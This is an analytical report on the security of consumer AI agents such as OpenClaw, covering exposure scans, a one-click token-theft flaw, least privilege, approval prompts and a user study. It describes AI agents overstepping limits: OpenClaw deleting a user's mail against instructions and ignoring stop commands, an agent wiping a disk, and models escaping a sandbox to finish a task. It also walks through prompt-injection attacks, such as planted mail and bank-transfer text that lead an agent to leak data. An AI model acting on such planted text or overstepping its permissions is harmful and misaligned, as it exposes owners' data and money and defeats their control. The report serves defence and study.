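Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations range from at least 1,987, in OpenClaw Hub's guide, to 605,904, on a public list described in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. That article also promotes a service for running agents securely, so its total should be treated with caution. The main scans of early 2026, by Censys, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, reached totals between about 21,000 and 135,000. The 135,000 figure comes from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security, and also appears in blog posts about OpenClaw's popularity. CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals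 That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) adds a later count from Censys data.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages titled "Moltbot" or "clawdbot" |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Different installations seen over 13 days on the usual port |
| SecurityScorecard | early February | 40,214 | Installations, at 28,663 addresses |
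| SecurityScorecard | February, later update | over 135,000 | Installations on its live dashboard |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that responded to Censys, on four ports |

A port number tells a computer which program a connection is for, and OpenClaw normally uses port 18789. Cruz scanned only that port and counted every installation that appeared on any day, including those that were gone the next. Censys searched for the project's two older names a day after the third came into use, so it probably missed the newest copies.

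SecurityScorecard's first figure, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, shows that one address can have several installations. The company found more than 40,000 installations in its first 24 hours of scanning, and the number kept climbing, according to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. It had reached 135,000 when the news article *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* was published. SecurityScorecard attributes the rise to new users, but some of it may instead have come from a new scan reaching more of the internet, or from a total that still includes installations that have gone offline. Cruz's daily sweeps in almost the same weeks found less than a quarter as many.

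By Censys's counts, exposure nearly tripled between January and the end of March. The true rise may be smaller, because Censys switched from page titles to a broader set of clues between the two counts, but there is no good evidence of a fall. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53 percent between February and the end of March, but it gets that figure by comparing SecurityScorecard's count with Censys's later one.

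Most of the exposed installations Censys found in January still required a token for access. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly looked for control pages that were open to anyone and found hundreds in a quick search. On those pages, a stranger could read every password the agent used and months of its owner's private messages. The number of people in serious danger was therefore probably much smaller than any figure in the table, though a weak password can let a stranger into a protected installation too.

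These counts also don't describe the typical novice. About half of the 63,070 were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. People who install OpenClaw on a laptop at home mostly don't appear in the scans, and attackers who run similar scans mostly can't reach them. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some of those probing it knew the gateway's internal commands.

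### A flaw that the safe default did not stop

A flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253 also affected laptops at home. OpenClaw's control page could take a gateway's address from the link that opened it, then connect to that address without asking and send the owner's token. An attacker who got somebody to click a doctored link, or just visit a malicious site, could collect the token, turn off the agent's restrictions and run programs on the owner's computer. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), this worked even when the gateway accepted connections only from its own machine, because the victim's browser, running on that machine, made the connection for the attacker.

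OpenClaw (2026) released the corrected version, 2026.1.29, on 30 January, and the advisory followed on 2 February. The control page now asks the user to confirm a new address. On 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in an assessment attached to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), noted that a working demonstration of the attack existed and that a successful attacker would gain total control. It also judged that attackers could not automate the whole attack. Blaster could spread by itself, but this attack needed a click from each victim, which may be why the flaw did not produce a worm.

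SecurityScorecard has the only broad figures on missed updates. Its report came out on 9 February (SiliconANGLE, *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits*, 2026), ten days after the fix. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that strangers could take over 12,812 installations. A later update, in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, raises the count to 15,200, or 35.4 percent of 42,900 addresses. Infosecurity Magazine gives a higher figure from the same research, 63 percent vulnerable, perhaps because it includes lesser weaknesses.

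These figures cover several flaws, not just this one, and include only installations that a scanner could reach. They miss laptops with a local-only gateway, which the flaw affected just as much. Roughly a third of reachable copies were still open to takeover ten days after the fix. The share among home users is unknown but could easily be higher, since people who run servers have at least some habit of maintaining them.

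Some people were still installing versions with the flaw. Cruz's daily scans showed the number of Moltbot installations rising after the project changed its name to OpenClaw. The corrected version was the first to carry the new name, so anyone who followed an old tutorial and installed Moltbot got a copy without the fix.

### What users themselves describe

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, looked at exposure from the owners' side. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026, and used a language model to pick out 73,093 first-person accounts of using it. They also used the model to label each account with what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved, whether the writer got what they wanted and, where possible, what happened as a result.

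People who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. They had set that access when they installed the agent, by deciding which files, passwords and networks it could reach. One writer listed four protections that an owner had to add by hand. Another had put OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, which protects the files but may create the exposure that Cruz measured. Writers were least satisfied in posts about risk. They had what they wanted in only 10.7 percent of those posts, compared with 67.7 percent of posts about whether the agent did its job.

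This supports the idea that security is largely settled at installation, but the evidence is weaker than 73,093 posts might suggest. The finding that risk meant access comes from a close reading of about 20 excerpts on that subject, from a sample of 240. Reddit users who post about a new agent in its first months are enthusiasts, and one angry person can write many posts. People who don't know their agent has been hijacked don't post about it. Ma and colleagues also caution that they cannot show from their data that a narrower default would have prevented any incident.

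Posts about what the agent could access had the second-lowest satisfaction of the six groups, but they were far less common than posts about cost and reliability. Most of the 73,093 posts dealt with whether OpenClaw worked, what it could do on its own and how much it cost. An owner with those priorities will not spend long on settings that make the agent do less.

### Can a guide replace a safe default?

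Peter Steinberger, who started OpenClaw, wrote early in 2026 that "Most non-techies should not install this," but many did. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) explains seven risks in plain language and gives a countermeasure for each, with a one-page card to print. It advises owners to run the agent under a limited user account, install add-ons only from the official store and use prepaid credit so that a runaway task can't empty a bank account. It also offers a skill that applies the main security settings automatically.

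The advice is mostly sound, and users need it because OpenClaw's built-in protections stopped an average of only 17 percent of attacks across 47 scenarios in a test cited by Zheng and colleagues. But a guide helps only people who find it and finish it. If one novice in five finds this one and half of those complete every step, nine in ten novices still have the installer's default settings. AutoRun is a fair precedent, because Microsoft published a way to restrict it long before 2011, but infections fell sharply only when the update was delivered automatically.

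Some steps also take more knowledge than the guide assumes. It advises owners to install security fixes at once but wait three to five days for other updates, using the release notes to tell them apart. The notes for version 2026.1.29 open with the change of name, and the advisory about the flaw it fixed came three days later, so a careful novice might well have waited. Even experts can get these details wrong. Zheng and colleagues attribute CVE-2026-25253 to the gateway's trust in local requests, whereas the advisory attributes it to the unchecked address in the link.

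The guide also tells owners to restrict the control page to their own machine. That is already the default on an ordinary computer, and the people in Cruz's scans had overridden it because they wanted to reach the agent from their phones. They needed an easy, safe way to do that. OpenClaw's documentation recommends Tailscale, which connects a person's own devices over a private network. The installer could make this easy by setting up Tailscale for anyone who asks for remote access.

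Zheng and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether people follow the steps in their guide and are safer as a result. A guide can still help with decisions that can't be built into an installer, such as whether to connect a work mailbox. Ma and colleagues recommend that agents come with narrow access, a spending limit and lasting approvals, which owners can loosen without using a command line. These defaults are likely to protect novices more than any guide would.

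### One flaw for everyone

A vendor-hosted agent avoids most missed updates, because its maker can fix a flaw for every user at once. Until the maker does so, every user is exposed to the flaw, which may be in a default setting the maker chose.

Rough numbers illustrate the trade-off. If a serious flaw appears in a vendor-hosted agent with Muse's 3 million weekly users and the vendor fixes it in 12 hours, those users are exposed for a combined 36 million hours. If 35 percent of OpenClaw's 135,000 reachable installations stay unpatched for ten days, their owners are exposed for a combined 11 million hours or so, less than a third as many. But the vendor-hosted agent is much safer for an individual, who is exposed for 12 hours rather than the 240 or more faced by the owner of an unpatched OpenClaw installation.

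The 12 hours also start only when the maker notices the flaw. If criminals find it first and use it quietly, everyone stays exposed until the maker finds out. Central repair can go wrong as well. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, before most of their owners knew the update existed.

The history of missed updates supports a forecast only for self-hosted agents. The next time OpenClaw fixes a flaw that lets strangers run programs on its users' machines, at least a fifth of the copies reachable from the internet will still be vulnerable 30 days later. The SecurityScorecard figure was about a third after ten days, and between 15 and 76 percent of browser users were behind after three weeks when they had to update themselves. The forecast applies only while owners have to install updates themselves,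 and it fails if a public scan of version numbers finds a smaller share. If OpenClaw makes automatic updating the default and a fifth of copies are still vulnerable after a month, the lesson drawn from Chrome would be wrong for agents.

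## Programs and agents that hold all of their user's authority

A program with safe defaults and every update installed can still destroy its user's files if the operating system gives it access to them. On Windows 95, even a card game from a free disc could do that, because every program had all of its user's rights. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had already written in 1975 that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, a rule they called least privilege. Home computers did not have even part of this protection until more than thirty years after that.

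### How Windows and phones took rights away from programs

Windows NT, which went on sale in 1993, had separate accounts for administrators and ordinary users. An administrator could change anything, while an ordinary user could run programs but couldn't alter Windows or open another user's private files. This design reached most homes with Windows XP, released in 2001. But XP's setup made each account it created an administrator, and most home users never changed that, so a virus they ran by mistake could do about as much damage as on Windows 95.

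XP also offered a limited account, but people who tried it found that many of their programs failed. A game might save its high scores in its own program folder, where a limited user couldn't write. The developers had rarely noticed, because they worked as administrators too. Users therefore stayed administrators, and because nearly every customer was one, developers kept writing programs that needed administrator rights.

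Microsoft broke this circle with Windows Vista, released to the public in January 2007. Programs now started with limited rights even when an administrator ran them, and Windows prompted the user for approval before granting more. To keep older programs working, Vista redirected some of their writes, so the game's high scores went into a folder the user owned. Some programs broke anyway and buyers complained, but developers finally had a reason to fix them. NT's protections already worked in 1993, so the thirteen-year delay was mostly due to the need to keep old programs running.

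In the second half of 2008, Microsoft's malware removal tool found infections about 60 percent less often on computers running Vista than on those running XP, each with its latest service pack. Vista differed from XP in many other ways, so limited rights account for only part of the difference. BeyondTrust, which sells software for removing administrator rights, calculated that working without those rights would have reduced the harm from 92 percent of the critical flaws Microsoft reported in 2008. The figure is a share of flaws rather than infections, and the company stood to gain from a high number.

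Limited accounts protect Windows and other people's files, but a program can still read and change everything its user can. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, encrypted victims' documents and demanded payment for the key. It needed no administrator rights, because the documents belonged to the person who had opened the attachment that carried it.

Phones closed most of that gap. Android has treated each app as a separate user since 2008, with private storage that other apps can't read, and an app needs permission to see the owner's contacts or location. iPhone apps run in similar isolation. Apple and Google could isolate apps from the start because users had no older phone apps that isolation would break. In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues examined 940 Android apps and found that about a third held permissions they didn't use, but even those apps couldn't open another app's private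 files.

On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can still read every document its user can, and a feature that stops unfamiliar programs from changing those documents is off by default. An agent installed on a Windows laptop today therefore has roughly the same access to the user's files as a card game had in 1995.

### What an agent inherits

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* points out that an agent running on its user's machine generally gets all of that user's privileges, which people rarely share even with people they trust. Those privileges now extend far beyond the machine. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token to present on later visits, and any program that can copy the token can act as that person without the password. While a home PC in 1995 held mostly documents, a laptop in 2026 also holds the means to send its owner's mail and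 spend its owner's money.

The essay proposes that each agent have its own account on the computer, with a list of the folders, commands and websites it may use. Operating systems can already do this. But James Wilson, the technology editor of a security news show, told Krebs on Security that far too many people put OpenClaw on their personal devices with no isolation at all. He would not use such an agent without a virtual machine, a separate network and strict firewall rules, which few novices could set up. A separate account also doesn't protect the user's mailbox once the agent has the password, because the mail is on someone else's server.

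### Three permissions that are dangerous together

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who writes the untrusted content can instruct such an agent to read the private data and send it out. If any one of the three is missing, the attacker has no private data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

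Suppose a mail assistant can search its owner's mailbox, read new messages and send replies. A stranger sends the owner a message that includes an instruction to find the latest email with a passport scan and forward it to a certain address. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message, treats the instruction as part of its job and forwards the scan. The summary may not mention this. The mail provider has no obvious reason to intervene, since the assistant used only permissions the owner had granted.

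| Permission removed | Effect on the theft | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Searching old mail | The scan is safe, but the assistant can still leak the new messages it reads | Answers that draw on past correspondence |
| Reading mail from strangers | The theft fails unless the attacker controls a contact's account | Summaries of enquiries, receipts and deliveries |
| Sending anything without the owner | The scan stays in the mailbox | Replies while the owner is asleep or busy |

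For most people, unattended sending is probably the easiest of these to give up, because the assistant can still write drafts for the owner to send. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* uses the same example, and recommends withholding the ability to send instead of telling the agent not to use it. This is harder in Gmail because Google's permission for outside programs to create drafts has also let them send messages. A drafts-only assistant therefore depends on its maker's software to block sending.

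An assistant that can open web pages can also leak a passport number without sending an email, by adding the number to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, which records every address that visitors request. Preventing leaks requires blocking all such routes. Allowing the assistant only to reply to emails doesn't work, because in this case the attacker sent the email it would be replying to. Allowing it to email only people the owner has written to before is better, but a plumber who gets most of his work from new customers would find such an assistant useless.

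It can be hard to tell which content is untrusted. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which they attacked a bank's own assistant by sending a two-cent transfer with instructions in its description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the banking app. Vissers and Van hamme work for a company that sells protection against such attacks. A bank statement is private, but anyone who sends the customer money can add text to it, so connecting an agent to a bank account can expose it to both private data and untrusted content.

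In June 2026, OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that switches off live browsing, deep research and agent mode to prevent data theft, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Users who want this protection have to give up the agent, and even then the protection was incomplete. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November that researchers had found a way around it, which OpenAI had to patch.

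The trifecta also describes only theft. A planted instruction to delete the mailbox needs no way to send anything out.

### Treating the agent like an operating system

Operating system designers assume that users will sometimes do foolish or hostile things, so they limit the damage. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies the same assumption to agents and treats the language model as the untrusted user. The ordinary program around the model acts as the kernel, the core of an operating system, which programs must go through to reach a file or the network. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and skills correspond to the programs themselves. If the program around the model works properly, it will refuse a request for a password file even when an attacker has completely fooled the model.

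Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on four open-source agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. The attacks came through a malicious skill or from a person who was allowed to message the agent. They tried each attack up to three times. They ran each agent on a virtual machine that they reset before every attack, and a monitor in the operating system recorded whether the agent actually accessed a forbidden file or sent a forbidden message.

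| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The original, with the most features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as the main goal | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small, under 6,000 lines in its core | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxing carried over to agents best. A sandbox hides parts of the computer from a program so that the program can't open them. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as stored passwords and the agent's own code. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed to stop one because of small mistakes, and Nanobot stopped all five. But Nanobot's sandbox is off until the owner turns it on, as Pirch and colleagues did, and it works only on Linux,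 so a family that installs Nanobot on a Windows laptop doesn't get this protection.

Filters on outgoing connections also carry over to agents. NemoClaw was the only one of the four that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address. But all four would message outsiders on an attacker's orders, and all four let one user read another's conversations. The leak between users matters less in a household where only one person uses the agent.

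Memory is harder to isolate. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, which other programs can't read. But all four agents add the results from every tool to one long text that the model reads, so a line from a malicious web page is still there when the agent next opens the mailbox. Pirch and colleagues think developers could give each tool only the text it needs, but they found no deliberate attempt to do so in these agents.

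Pirch and colleagues have no complete defense against indirect prompt injection. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything in it. Language models have no equivalent way to mark text as data, so Pirch and colleagues want developers to label text by its source and put the checks outside the model.

In the table's totals, stealing a password counts the same as editing a log, so the totals don't measure risk. Most of the runs used a single open-weight model, but when Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw attacks with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still succeeded, some after rewording. The tests date from about May 2026, so OpenClaw 2.0 may do better. Some of the flaws they found would be quick to fix. For example, OpenClaw's security audit searches skills for a dangerous command but missed it when the opening bracket was on the next line.

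### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a design called CaMeL that enforces a separation between instructions and data by splitting the agent in two. CaMeL doesn't rely on training a model to resist planted instructions.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. A planning model receives only that request and writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. A second model reads the notes, but it has no tools and can only fill in the blanks the program leaves. If somebody has added "forward all invoices to this address" to the notes, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step for forwarding invoices.

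An attacker could still write a false address for Bob in the notes. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may see it. Before the document goes out, the interpreter checks whether it may be sent to an address that came from the notes. If the rules don't allow that, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

AgentDojo tests agents on tasks in simulated mail, banking, travel and chat accounts. CaMeL completed 77 percent of these tasks with its security guarantee in force, while the same kind of agent without protection completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text per task at the median, which roughly triples the computing cost. That is a serious drawback for companies that already find consumer agents expensive to run.

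The small loss of seven points understates the loss of flexibility, because in most of these tasks the planner can work out the steps from the request alone. It can't do that for "deal with whatever my landlord's email asks for", because the steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read. Such open-ended errands are much of the appeal of Muse and dots. Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive which data, and novices won't. CaMeL doesn't prevent a planted sentence from making a summary wrong, since the summary has to come from the text that contains it.

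CaMeL is therefore better suited to tasks with fixed steps, such as paying a known bill, than to a general assistant. A vendor could use it for those tasks and a less restrictive design for the rest, but attackers would then target the less restrictive one.

### What a dot's own computer protects

A dot has a separate cloud computer, which isolates it much as a phone isolates apps. If the dot downloads a malicious program, it runs in a data centre rather than on the laptop that holds the owner's personal files, unless the owner has also let the dot work on that laptop.

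A dot's cloud computer contains little worth stealing when it is new. The dot gets its authority from the apps its user chooses to connect (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Once someone connects a mailbox, the dot can access years of correspondence on Google's or Microsoft's servers. Isolating the dot's computer doesn't limit that access, so an attacker who can get the dot to forward a message can steal mail without breaking out of the computer.

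Anthropic has seen files leave an isolated machine in this way. It built an agent called Claude Cowork for office workers who can't be expected to judge technical commands, and at first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine that could access only the folder its user had chosen. Outside researchers then found that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude send other files from that folder to an attacker, through an online service that the machine needed to reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that the data got out even though the isolation held. The company has since blocked that route.

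OpenAI also has several protections that apply to what a dot does rather than where it runs. When a user approves a login saved in 1Password, the password goes to the website without passing through the model, so planted instructions can't make the model reveal it. But the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). One approval may therefore cover many later visits, and an attacker who can direct the dot while it is signed in doesn't need the password.

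A dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents in ChatGPT, can't change a password or transfer money, because the user has to take over for those steps. This is a simple case of least privilege, since an attacker can't trick the dot into using a power it lacks. When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, its connections to the user's apps are read-only, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). It therefore can't send stolen data out through those apps, though it could still leak data if it can open any web address at the time. On assigned tasks, an automatic reviewer checks actions that could affect an account or share information, and a monitoring system can stop the dot. OpenAI concedes that its defences reduce the risk from planted instructions but don't eliminate it.

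CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents at work inside customers' accounts. Banks have less control over these agents, because an agent that signs in through a bank's ordinary website can do everything the customer can do there, and any limits have to come from the agent's maker. Banks in Britain and the European Union already have to let customers give outside companies access to account information without the power to make payments. An agent that used this route could still read the statement, including the two-cent messages, but a planted instruction could not make it move money through the connection.

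### Harm without an attacker

In late February 2026 OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She messaged it to stop, but it kept going, and she couldn't shut it down from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post that Krebs on Security quotes.

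Yue later gave a likely cause. A model can take in only so much text, so when a session grows too long, the agent replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The setup had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. Pirch and colleagues make the general point that security guidance in the text an agent reads is only a suggestion, which later text can override.

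A permission would have survived the compaction. If OpenClaw's connection to Yue's mailbox had allowed it to label messages but not delete them, the messages would still have been there even if it had lost every instruction she gave. This would have been less convenient, since she wanted to clear out old mail. A compromise is to let the agent move messages to the bin, where Gmail keeps them for 30 days. Yue's expertise didn't protect her, and novices are less likely to know that an instruction in a chat is different from a permission.

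Least privilege offers less protection in a case that The Guardian reported in September 2026, in which a Muse user's home address went to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. An agent that arranges sales has to message strangers, and it probably needs the address too, so that it can tell buyers where to collect their purchases. Sending the address is helpful after the owner has agreed to a visit and alarming before, but a permission to send messages doesn't distinguish between the two. Meta could require the owner to approve each release of the address, much as OpenAI requires owners to make bank transfers themselves, but every such rule adds an interruption.

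The comparison with PCs is weakest here. Excess privileges on a PC were dangerous mostly because an attacker might exploit them. Word on Windows 95 had the right to delete every photograph on the disk, but it never used that right unless it had a bug or a virus had infected it. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it may use any right it holds. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* mentions a Google agent that accidentally wiped a user's whole disk, and Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published a rate of such accidents per thousand users, but they suggest that narrow permissions would be worth having for agents even if nobody attacked them.

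The history of Windows suggests that vendors will find it hard to narrow those permissions once users rely on agents that can do everything. Isolation is easier to provide, and Meta and OpenAI provided it at launch, as Apple and Google did with phones. If that reading is right, most harm from these products will come from agents using access that their owners granted. Such access will be involved in at least four in five of the publicly documented cases up to the end of 2027 in which Muse or a dot leaks data, loses files or misspends money. A fair test of this prediction needs at least ten documented cases. It fails if more than a fifth of them involve an agent or an attacker breaking out of the cloud computer or reaching another customer's data, in which case the virtual machines would need attention before the permissions.

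## What untrained users do with warnings and approval requests

When a permission is too useful to withhold but too dangerous to grant in advance, software makers usually ask the user each time. This leaves the decision to the person who knows what they want, but it protects them only if they read the request, understand it and are willing to refuse.

People pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it without anything bad happening, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and will probably approve it without reading it.

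### Prompts in Windows Vista and on Android

Windows Vista showed approval prompts through a feature called User Account Control. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of these prompts, and 91 percent after the first service pack, according to *User Account Control*, an October 2008 blog post by Microsoft's Ben Fathi. In one Microsoft lab study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. With new designs that Microsoft was testing for Windows 7, 83 percent could give such details.

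A 91 percent approval rate does not prove that people were careless, because most prompts came up when the user had just started something, such as installing a printer, and the right answer was yes. To measure attention, a researcher has to slip in a request that people should refuse and count how many refuse it. Microsoft's figures don't include such a test.

The prompts did change what developers did. In Vista's first months, 775,312 different programs and tasks triggered them, and by August 2008 only 168,149 did. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* describes how Windows 7 then removed the prompt from several routine jobs, such as installing drivers from Windows Update. Vista's prompts probably made Windows safer mainly by annoying customers until programmers stopped demanding rights they didn't need. The maker of an agent can respond to the same annoyance in a worse way, by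 letting the agent keep its permissions and use them without asking the user.

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before each installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list during a given installation. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, and 42 percent of laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed.

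Even so, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions list. Such a careful minority can protect everyone else, because an app requests the same permissions on every phone and one suspicious user can warn others in a review. But an agent's request is specific to what one user is doing at that moment, so nobody else can check it for them.

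### Browser warnings, where design mattered

A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm a website's identity. In 2009 Joshua Sunshine and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked 100 people to look up information on their bank's website and showed each person one of five versions of this warning, with 20 people per version. Eighteen of the 20 who saw the Firefox 2 warning ignored it and continued to the bank's website, as did 18 of the 20 who saw Internet Explorer 7's. Firefox 3's warning was much harder to get past than Firefox 2's, and only 11 of 20 continued. Nine of the 20 who saw one of the researchers' own designs continued.

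In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt measured how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during real use of Firefox and Chrome. People clicked through fewer than a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and about a fifth of Chrome's. They clicked through 33 percent of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome. Part of that gap arose because Firefox remembered exceptions, so its users didn't see repeat warnings for them.

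These results contradict the common belief that nearly everyone ignores every warning. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) repeats a claim that users click through more than 90 percent of certificate warnings. That figure is about right for the worst designs in the 2009 experiment but much too high for either browser in 2013.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with a prominent button for leaving the site and a less obvious way to continue. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had failed to make people understand the warning, but that many more people turned back. A browser maker can steer people this way because leaving a suspicious site is nearly always the safe choice and usually a minor inconvenience. Approval requests from an agent have no such safe answer, because refusing them all would make the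 agent useless.

### Why ignoring security advice can be rational

Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that users who reject security advice are often right to do so. Suppose an attack catches 1 percent of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user then loses six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user more than a second a day to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

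He thought heeding certificate warnings was an especially poor use of users' time, because nearly all of them resulted from site owners' mistakes rather than attacks. Advice also tends to describe the worst-case harm rather than the average harm users experience. Security experts who count only the harm ignore the value of users' time.

The argument compares only the costs and benefits to the person who receives the advice, so it leaves out harm to other people, such as the spam that a hijacked computer sends to strangers. It also depends on the average loss, which is likely to be higher for someone whose agent can reach their mail and money.

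### A simulated day with an agent

The most direct evidence on novices comes from an experiment in August 2026. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed the decisions of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions, starting with email and the calendar, then a trip to the airport, then tidying up afterwards.

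Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's stated goals. In the other seven, the agent overreached by trying to call the airport, add $12 of travel insurance, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read recent bank transactions, post publicly that the user was travelling, buy a $25 lounge pass and read private messages. Each request described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so participants needed no technical knowledge to judge it.

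Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model reviewed each action, let some through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

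| | Approve every action | Model review, then user | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 97 of 245 such actions. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who reviewed every action themselves (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions, so the groups that blocked more overreach were not just refusing everything.

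The rules failed because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced 199 approval requests for overreaching actions, and participants approved 133 of them, or 66.8 percent. Only 15 overreaching actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

The clearest example is private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without any loss to the participant. Ten of 35 people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they could not know what the agent would try later, but it meant they had to decide when the action was presented as part of a helpful-looking errand. Before the day began, participants had said how they would treat some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered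 "never" later received a request for that action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

It is less clear why the people with rules approved so many more requests than the other groups. Selection could be part of the answer, since the strictest people had chosen "never" and did not see those requests. But it can't explain all of the difference. Even if actions blocked by a "never" rule count as refusals, 60 percent of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, against 40 percent among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the danger. People in all three groups, including the one with the weakest protection, reported a strong sense of control.

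In the model-review group, the model referred ten actions to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants then approved those seven 46.1 percent of the time. If the model had blocked all ten instead, no overreach would have gone ahead, but three of the 11 necessary actions would also have failed.

Many users would have welcomed some of the actions Yan counts as overreach. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 percent allowed the call to the airport, while 21 percent allowed the public post about travelling. The three groups rank in the same order without the airport call, approving 32, 40 and 61 percent of the other overreaching requests they saw.

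The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at risk, which may have made participants less careful than they would be at home. The assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. An analysis of the 94 people originally assigned at random gave a slightly larger gap. The study has a single author, and nobody has repeated it yet.

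The study probably also makes human judgement look better than it is. More than a third of the actions were overreach, and a user whose agent misbehaved that often would stop using it. When bad requests are rarer, people have more chance to become habituated to approval requests.

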